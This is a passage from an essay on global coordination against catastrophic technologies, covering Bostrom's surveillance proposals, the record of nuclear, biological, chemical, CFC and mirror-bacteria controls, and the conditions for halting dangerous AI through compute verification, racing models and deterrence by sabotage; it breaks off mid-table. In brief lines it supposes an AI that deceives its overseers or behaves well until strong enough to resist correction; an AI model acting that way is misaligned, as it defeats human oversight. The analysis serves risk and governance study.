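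Bostrom cited reports that the plotters of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the briefcases used to authorize a Soviet nuclear launch. The coup collapsed within days, partly because soldiers and officers would not act against the crowds in Moscow. An automated police force that obeyed its commander would have followed orders to do so. Solving the control problem would therefore remove the danger that the Panopticon's AI might deceive its officers, but would increase the danger that whoever commands the system could use it to impose tyranny.

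Bostrom also raised the possibility that AI could make it easier for a ruler to kill much of the population. Today, this would probably start a revolt and ruin the economy, but AI police and robot workers could remove both obstacles. He thought that in many cases they would also weaken the ruler's reasons for killing, since a secure and very rich government could easily afford to give everyone a good standard of living. That is some comfort, but it would leave people dependent on the ruler's goodwill.

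*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions against treating concentrated power as a catastrophe in itself. It adds that giving everyone access to powerful AI is not automatically safe either, because somebody then has to monitor what they do with it. According to the paper, anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power should explain how the power would become harmful and why the usual means of correction would fail. This is a reasonable demand to make of vague warnings about big technology companies. But for the singleton-lite and the Panopticon, it is easy to explain why correction would fail. Both exist to stop small groups from secretly acquiring the means to challenge everyone else, and a resistance movement is such a group.

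Bostrom suggested requiring several independent organizations to give permission before the system could operate, and showing officials only the information they needed. The software could also send each suspicious feed, with identities hidden, to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. With 80,000 alarms a day, each person on Earth would have to review a feed about once every three years. This would protect people from an officer with a grudge, but not from somebody who secretly changed the software that decides which feeds to send. Members of an unpopular minority might also be reported to the authorities because ten of the 100 reviewers were against them.

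Another option is to build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly switched off until a dangerous invention appears. Bostrom admitted that this would carry some of the same risk. He quoted a warning that cameras in people's homes, even if the police used them lawfully for years, would be hard to dismantle and too useful to anyone who later wanted to abuse them. But he thought a careful project in calm times might reduce the overall risk of tyranny if the alternative was a reckless one during a crisis. Even without such a project, he thought surveillance might spread gradually because people find it convenient, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that democracies have significantly increased their spending on AI surveillance.

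Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous the world would be otherwise. Suppose an agency eliminated every technological threat to civilization but had a 0.2% chance each year, or about 18% over a century, of falling permanently into the hands of a tyrant. If civilization would otherwise have had a 0.1% chance of destruction each year, or about 10% over the century, the agency would make a permanent disaster more likely. If the yearly chance would have been 1%, or about 63% over the century, the agency would be much safer for anyone who considers the two outcomes equally bad. Bostrom takes roughly this position, saying that the case for such institutions is about as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable. The case is weaker if, as Ćirković worries, oppression creates more would-be destroyers, because the agency would then add to the threat it was supposed to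 remove.

The risk of tyranny also depends on when the enforcement agency is founded. An agency founded before AI can do police work depends on staff who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, while one founded later could need hardly any staff. AI may raise q, the chance that humanity coordinates in time for the later hurdle, mainly by making enforcement easier. If so, it also makes it easier for a few people to take control of enforcement and keep it.

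## How well states have restrained destructive technologies so far

Nobody has set up anything like the singleton-lite or the Panopticon, so the evidence about adequate coordination has to come from weaker arrangements that governments have tried. Four of them concern nuclear weapons, biological weapons, chemical weapons and the gases that destroy the ozone layer. A fifth case, mirror bacteria, is unusual because the scientists gave up the work before anyone had succeeded. Christiano's model depends on the probability that institutions can stop every dangerous actor, and these cases give some idea of how close governments have come and which actors evaded them.

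### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to the UN commission created that January. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, beginning with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would get rid of its roughly nine bombs once the system was working.

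The Soviet Union instead wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls later. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before inspections began, so they couldn't have detected the bomb that Soviet scientists were secretly building. The American plan would have made the Soviet Union reveal its military sites to a rival that still had a monopoly on the bomb. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, about as long as Franck and his colleagues had expected the American lead to last.

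The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the closest any government has come to formally proposing adequate coordination for a weapon. Its failure is discouraging because only one country had the bomb and everyone had just seen what it could do. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, and he probably would not have accepted any plan with real inspections.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, and they promised to negotiate about disarmament. All the other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for help with peaceful nuclear energy. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check this promise mainly by accounting. Governments declare their uranium and plutonium, and the inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and look for discrepancies.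 They aim to notice quickly if 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, roughly enough for one bomb.

Inspectors can't find undeclared nuclear material by checking a government's own accounts. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre and found nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings at the same site. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. It then got its members to agree on stronger inspection powers, including wider access to undeclared places, but each country can choose whether to accept them.

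In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. There were four then and there are nine now. China and Israel got the bomb before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and India, Pakistan and North Korea got it afterwards. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

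This is a much better result than Kennedy feared, but the treaty is only part of the reason. His numbers were a warning rather than a careful forecast. Many countries that could have built a bomb didn't need one because they were under American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Countries have also used force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The effect of these attacks is disputed, since Iraq put more effort into its secret programme after 1981.

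North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium declaration didn't match their samples, which gave other states 14 years' warning before the first test. A freeze that the United States negotiated in 1994 collapsed in 2002. North Korea then used the treaty's exit clause, which requires three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006. Outside estimates put its arsenal at about 50 warheads by 2025. Inspections detected the problem, but other states had no good way to act on it. Sanctions didn't change the government's mind, and an attack would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire.

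Arms control between the United States and Russia limits the damage a war could do and gives each side information about the other's forces, but doesn't affect which countries have nuclear weapons. Together with cuts each country made on its own, it helped shrink the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. New START, the last of the treaties, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

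New START expired in February 2026, leaving US and Russian strategic weapons without a limit for the first time in decades. The summary of the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue. According to the article, Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for the time being, but Washington preferred to hold out for a better agreement that included China.

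China has little reason to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the other two. An equal limit at China's level would require the United States and Russia to scrap almost nine-tenths of their warheads, while one at their level would let China expand its arsenal eightfold. The three presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

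The end of New START is relevant to Christiano's assumption that coordination is permanent once humanity achieves it. The two governments spent decades building a system of limits and inspections, and it collapsed in about six years while they still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile purposes. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

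The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the Biological Weapons Convention's official documents, violated it from the start. After signing, it expanded its weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people, partly through Biopreparat, an organization that pretended to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they didn't grasp the scale of the programme until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but Russia has never let outsiders inspect its main military laboratories.

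The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for nearly twenty years while party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned it. Other countries found out mainly because someone defected, and smaller programmes may have stayed secret for lack of a defector.

Checking for biological weapons is much harder than checking for nuclear weapons. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a government can destroy its stock before an inspector arrives and grow a new one from a single vial. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that visits would expose the secrets of its companies and defence laboratories without catching determined cheats. Both objections have some force, though visits might have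 made a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to hide.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, more than fifty years after it came into force. In December 2022 its members created a working group to discuss compliance and verification, among other issues, and asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The group's December 2024 session ended without agreement. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to verify compliance with the convention with the help of AI.

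### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for international inspections, which the biological convention does not. Members must declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit ordinary plants that make or use chemicals suitable for weapons. Nearly every country has joined, though Egypt, Israel and North Korea have not.

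Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia and the United States owned more than 90%. The original deadline for destroying them was 2007. The United States finished last, in July 2023, because burning or neutralizing old nerve gas safely was slow and expensive. Still, countries have eliminated every declared stockpile, and they have not come close to doing the same with nuclear weapons.

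Syria shows that removing a country's declared chemical weapons does not necessarily remove all of them. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people; the American government estimated more than 1,400. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, which then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Ships had carried the last of these out of the country by June 2014. In April 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. A joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than a hundred sites might have been involved in the programme, far more than Syria had declared.

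Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in 2017. A few months later, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in the English town of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has probably prevented a great deal of harm. It made chemical weapons rarer and eliminated the two largest declared stockpiles, which belonged to Russia and the United States. But these were also the easiest to give up, because both countries had nuclear weapons and soldiers with masks and suits can survive a gas attack. Syria's government found chemical weapons more useful against poorly protected rebels and civilians, and it kept some.

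### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is usually the first example people give of successful global cooperation. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries signed the protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened it to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every country has now joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040.

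Phasing out CFCs was easier than disarmament for several reasons. A few large chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, decided it could sell substitutes instead. The substitutes were fairly cheap, and rich countries created a fund to pay for the change in poorer ones. The United States expected to gain even if it acted alone, because the cost of replacing CFCs was small compared with the cost of extra skin cancers.

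The Montreal Protocol also required members to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out. As more countries joined, those still outside had fewer customers for their CFCs and fewer places to buy them. This reversed the usual incentive to be the last holdout. If every other country gave up its nuclear weapons, for example, the one that kept them would become extremely powerful.

Some producers still broke the ban. In 2018 researchers reported that one banned gas, CFC-11, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected because emissions had risen since about 2013. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

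That is an excellent result for the ozone layer, which can survive a few thousand extra tonnes of CFCs a year. It would have been fatal with the kind of technology Bostrom worried about most, where a single breach is enough to cause a catastrophe. The violations continued for about five years, even though the gas can be detected from across an ocean.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. The immune systems of people, animals and plants recognize bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, as do the viruses and microbes that kill bacteria in the wild. A mirror bacterium might therefore cause infections that the body can't fight, and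 spread through soil and water with little to stop it.

Nobody has made a mirror cell. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says the ability to do so is at least a decade away and would take large investments. But in 2019 the US National Science Foundation had already given $4 million to a team that wanted to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work. They did so even though a group of scientists had warned about the danger in the journal *Science* in 1992, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026).

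In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a much more detailed warning in the same journal, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024) points out that several of them had wanted to make mirror bacteria themselves. One of these, the biochemist Kate Adamala, told Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism* that scientists usually act only after something happens, which in this case would be too late. By February 2026 the group didn't think any researchers were still actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

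Funders and governments have moved more slowly:

- Several American funders have said they won't pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.
- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wrote in March 2026 that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.
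- An American and a Chinese arms-control organization jointly declared that nobody should ever create such organisms, as GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reported in July.
- In the same month, the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating them.

The American policy is the strongest of these steps, but it has large gaps. Mirror organisms appear only in a footnote to a broader ban on making pathogens more dangerous. Laboratories that receive no federal money are encouraged, but not required, to follow similar procedures, and according to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. Designing an organism on a computer is still allowed unless foreign entities of concern are involved. In a public statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function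 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the broader ban would make the country worse at dealing with outbreaks. No government had banned mirror-life research by law as of September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

Of the five cases, mirror life is the nearest to pre-emption, because the people best placed to build it stopped at least a decade before they could have finished. It is also a very easy test of restraint, since the scientists who withdrew lost an interesting project, but no country or company had to give up a weapon or a product. WHO sees few benefits from mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity, and thinks chemists could make useful mirror molecules without it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasted mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage.

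The harder disagreements are about the intermediate steps toward mirror bacteria. A mirror ribosome, the machine that would build a mirror cell's proteins, could make new drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also bring mirror bacteria much closer. Some scientists call it a red line, while others want to build it. The evidence on the danger is also incomplete. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against the bacteria, but that it is less certain whether they could escape the immune system. A voluntary agreement among the scientists of 2024 may do little to prevent the work if experiments make the danger look smaller, or if the work becomes cheap enough for a small laboratory to try.

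### Which features went with success

| Technology | Who could build or use it | Scarce inputs | Ease of checking | Military value | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Dozens of states | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Good at declared sites, poor at secret ones | Very high | Nine nuclear states, up from four in 1963 |
| Biological weapons | Most states and some groups | Few | Very poor | Disputed | Ban without inspectors, and a huge secret Soviet programme |
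| Chemical weapons | Most states and some groups | Some ingredients | Fairly good for large stockpiles | Low against protected troops | All declared stockpiles destroyed, but Syria went on using them |
| CFCs | A few large companies at first | Industrial chemical plants | Very good, from air samples | None | About 99% eliminated, with some cheating |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Rare skills and mirror molecules | Untested | Probably very low | Scientists abandoned early work, but no legal ban |

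The clearest pattern is that countries give up technologies they don't much want. CFCs had good substitutes and mirror bacteria have no obvious use, while no country that relied on nuclear weapons for its security has agreed to eliminate them. This pattern is of limited help, because governments disagree about which technologies are useful. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 partly because the country had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones as well. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but still wanted biological ones.

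Scarce inputs seem to matter mainly because they keep small groups from building the weapons that need them. No terrorist group has built a nuclear bomb, but Aum Shinrikyo made sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Scarcity has delayed states more often than it has stopped them. A determined government can make its own plutonium, as North Korea did, or buy the equipment to enrich uranium, as Libya did from a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

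Inspections help, though less than their supporters sometimes suggest. Inspectors can watch a country destroy its nerve gas, but they can't watch it destroy germs that nobody has declared. Even when the outside world knew about a violation, as it did with North Korea's plutonium and Syria's sarin, either a powerful government protected the violator or stopping it would have done too much harm. An institution able to restrain the worst technologies would need a way to act on what its inspectors find, even against a government with a nuclear-armed ally.

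By that standard, none of the four older arrangements succeeded. Each reduced the danger but failed to stop at least one serious violator. Laplace's rule of succession offers a crude way to turn this record into a probability. It estimates the chance of success next time as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), which for no successes in four attempts is 1/6, or about 0.17. That is far below the one half that Christiano gave for q.

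I wouldn't put much weight on 0.17. Governments never believed that a single hidden stock of sarin would end the world, and they might have tried much harder if they had. The technology at the later hurdle could be more frightening than anything in the table, or it could be cheap and badly wanted by every country, like the battery-powered bomb in the easy-nukes thought experiment. With only five cases and four features, a person can find a pattern to support almost any theory. The cases also aren't independent, since the same few governments and the same Cold War shaped most of them.

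This history is also biased as evidence because it can't include the kind of failure that matters most. If a technology had destroyed civilization, nobody would be here to add it to the table. The bias is weaker for nuclear weapons than for an engineered plague, since even an all-out nuclear war would probably leave some people alive to record it.

Even without this problem, the absence of a nuclear war is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Suppose the annual chance of one has been constant since the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. The chance of getting through 77 years without a war is about 93% if the annual risk is 0.1%, and still about 46% if it is 1%. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now be only about 67% confident in the lower one.

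Some of the details suggest that luck played a part. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered it. His superiors might also have doubted an attack with only five missiles, so luck may have mattered less in that case than at Sverdlovsk, where the wind carried most of the anthrax away from the centre of a city of more than a million people. Anthrax also rarely spreads from one person to another.

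## What it would take to stop dangerous AI from being built

Governments set up international inspections for nuclear and chemical weapons only after armies had used them. Pre-emption is harder, because governments would have to stop dangerous AI before anyone had seen it do any damage. Christiano took this success for granted when he replied that an orderly society never gets as far as building unsafe AI. In practice it depends on at least five conditions:

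- Enough powerful people believe in the danger before it arrives.
- Only a few actors can build dangerous AI, because it needs scarce inputs.
- Governments can check whether others are cheating.
- Developers expect to gain more by holding back than by racing.
- Somebody can stop those who go ahead anyway.

Strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, if only two companies in the world could build dangerous AI, inspectors would have to watch only those two.

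### Agreement that the danger is real

A government won't close one of its most valuable industries over a danger it doesn't believe in. But many experts do take the danger from AI seriously. In a 2023 survey of researchers at the top AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cited this survey in support of a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that doubts developers will learn to align superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at everything) before they build it. They concluded, however, that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop.

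Concern has spread since then. By September 2026, people in both industry and government were calling for a pause on the most advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that President Trump was resisting calls from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for more oversight of their industry.

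People can also agree that AI is dangerous and draw opposite conclusions about what to do, because a government that fears its rival's AI more than its own has a reason to speed up. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

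A serious accident with a weaker system might change minds about AI, as the Antarctic ozone hole did about CFCs. But a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction would give no such warning. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will acquire a dangerous ability, so a government that waits for proof of danger may get it too late to act.

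### Few builders and scarce chips

The most capable AI systems are trained on thousands of specialized chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore count almost every new chip. Franck and his colleagues faced a harder problem with uranium, because countries with deposits can mine it themselves.

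Outsiders can also count many of the chips already in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page in the research group's directory of data centres, describes a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI used satellite pictures, a model of the cooling equipment's power use, and information about Huawei's chips to estimate that the site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, and that its computers use 170 megawatts. In November 2026 Epoch AI put that capacity at only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

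China's chip shortage looks likely to last for a while. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get about nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, which would make its total output of computing power roughly a hundred times larger. Exports could close some of the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Bessent said China had ordered few of them because it wants to build its own supply chain.

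Two governments have influence over nearly everyone who could build the most powerful AI systems, which makes a treaty easier. But counting chips is becoming a less effective way to control AI, for three reasons.

The most predictable obstacle is better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have reduced the computation needed by a factor of seven by itself.

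Downloadable models are another problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and modify the model, and no treaty can recall the copies.

The third is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. It is one, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

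Who is right matters for pre-emption. If Chinese companies depend mainly on copying, they would slow down when the Americans did because they would have nothing better to copy, so an American pause would be safer than it looks. If they depend mainly on their own research, a pause would let them take the lead. In either case, distillation lets a developer with few chips get more out of them, so a chip shortage holds back the leaders more reliably than the followers.

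In late 2026, scarcity still makes it possible to identify nearly everyone who could train a frontier model. It helps much less against someone content to be a year or two behind, which becomes a serious problem once models that far behind are dangerous.

### Checking that nobody is cheating

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and whether anyone is using them to train a forbidden model. Running an existing model would remain legal under most proposals. Scher and colleagues combine several methods, each of which has gaps:

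| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, heat and power use | Large data centres | Small ones, and what the chips are computing |
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that go missing | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Whether the declared chips are still there | Undeclared sites |
| Slow connections between chips | Prevents most training, which needs fast ones | New methods that train over slow connections |
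| Rerunning a sample of declared work | False declarations | Work on undeclared chips |
| Controls built into the chips | Use of chips anywhere in the world | Tampering, and older chips without the controls |
| Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers | Secret research | Loyal staff, and research done mostly by AI |

How much a cheat could achieve depends on how large a data centre they could hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find one with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

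A thousand H100s cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, a hidden site with that many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's draft would allow anyone to use for training, in about 12 days. A run of that size would only produce something like a good model from 2025, and a run a hundred times larger would take the site more than three years. Small sites are dangerous mainly when combined with better algorithms, so a treaty that counted chips and ignored research would gradually stop working.

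Controls built into chips would make inspections less intrusive, since inspectors could monitor the chips remotely. In 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could resist a government trying to cheat in secret. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought that inspectors would need physical access until then.

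Nobody carries out such inspections today. Even the American government, which restricts chip sales to China, knows little about how China uses the computing power it already has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't find out unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. AI should still be fairly easy to inspect compared with biological weapons, since a government can regrow its stock of those from a single vial. But the longer governments wait, the more chips inspectors will have to find, and the fewer chips anyone will need to hide to build dangerous AI.

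### Why developers race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models developers who cut corners on safety even though they all fear a disaster. Each of n teams has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. The AI is safe with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

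A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If all the teams are equally cautious, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that gives up a small amount of caution, δ, raises its chance of winning by about δ/μ. Turning a rival's safe victory into its own is worth es, so it gains esδ/μ. But its AI is now less safe in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it δ/n. The gain and the loss balance when

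s = μ/(ne),

or at full caution if this is more than 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the caution, and so does doubling the enmity.

If all the teams know each other's skill, only the leading team's lead over the next one, Δ, matters. The leader chooses a caution of Δ/e, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would prefer to cut its own caution and overtake it. With more teams, the two best are usually closer together, so the leader has less room to be careful.

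The table shows the average chance that the first AI is safe if enmity is at its maximum and skill matters as much as caution (e = 1 and μ = 1):

| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everybody knows everybody's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 17% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |

Knowing each other's skill makes things worse because two teams that know they are equally skilled abandon nearly all caution, and the extra care that a clear leader takes doesn't make up for it. Extra teams are not always harmful. If each team knows only its own skill and hardly minds losing, adding a team makes it more likely that a very skilled one wins, and skilled teams can be careful and still win.

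The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, since the model leaves out laws, reputations and the possibility that safe products sell better. But conditions in late 2026 are close to the model's bad case. At least five American companies are competing with each other and with several Chinese ones, and all of them can judge their rivals' skill fairly well from the AI systems those rivals release.

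The result also complicates the case for transparency. If inspectors tell two hostile governments that their AI projects are equally advanced, and nothing else changes, both may become more reckless. The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model have no way to stop together. A treaty would provide one, but the teams would need to see each other's work to trust it. So information helps if it comes with an agreement to stop, and may hurt otherwise. Reducing enmity helps either way. With five teams who know nothing about each other's skill, halving enmity raises the chance of a safe AI from 20% to 40%. Governments might reduce enmity by promising to share the profits of advanced AI, if the promises were credible.

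### Stopping a government that goes ahead anyway

Sanctions are the mildest way to enforce a ban, and the obvious sanction is refusing to sell chips. This would work well against a country with no chip industry. But the United States already restricts many chip sales to China because the two countries compete, so it has fewer left to withhold. AsiaOne reported that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was the best that China could buy with a licence, and that in November 2026 Washington also restricted chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A country already under sanctions for competing has less to lose by building something dangerous, and it has a strong reason to make its own chips, which would weaken future sanctions.

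In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed relying on the threat of sabotage. They argued that any great power would try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. It would first spy on the project, then sabotage it secretly, perhaps by getting an insider to spoil a training run. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Since every government can expect this, none should try to build superintelligence alone. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought the great powers were already roughly in this position.

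MAIM is attractive because it needs neither a treaty nor trust, but it is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a government has to strike first, at a country that hasn't attacked anybody, because it believes that an AI system is about to become too powerful. That country may have nuclear weapons and may not accept that justification.

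The attacker also has to decide when to strike. AI improves a little with each release, and no event like a nuclear test marks the point where a project becomes intolerable. A government that sets the threshold too low will bomb data centres that run ordinary businesses, while one that sets it too high may discover that a rival's project became intolerable months ago. A breakthrough in algorithms could put a project past the threshold without any change visible to satellites.

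Sabotage also delays dangerous AI by less than it appears to. Suppose an attack destroys a data centre with 100,000 chips and the owner needs two years to recover. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the owner can then get the same result from about 11,000 chips, which is close to the size that intelligence agencies might fail to find. The owner would also have good reason to put the replacement underground or spread it over several sites. Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor in 1981 had a similar effect on Saddam Hussein's nuclear programme.

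Sabotage therefore makes more sense as a last resort for enforcing a treaty than as a replacement for one. A treaty would establish in advance which projects are forbidden, so an attack on one would be less likely to look like the start of a war.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to meet all five conditions at once. It would forbid its members to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test whether a model fits that definition before training it, so the rules apply to the amount of computation instead:

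| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
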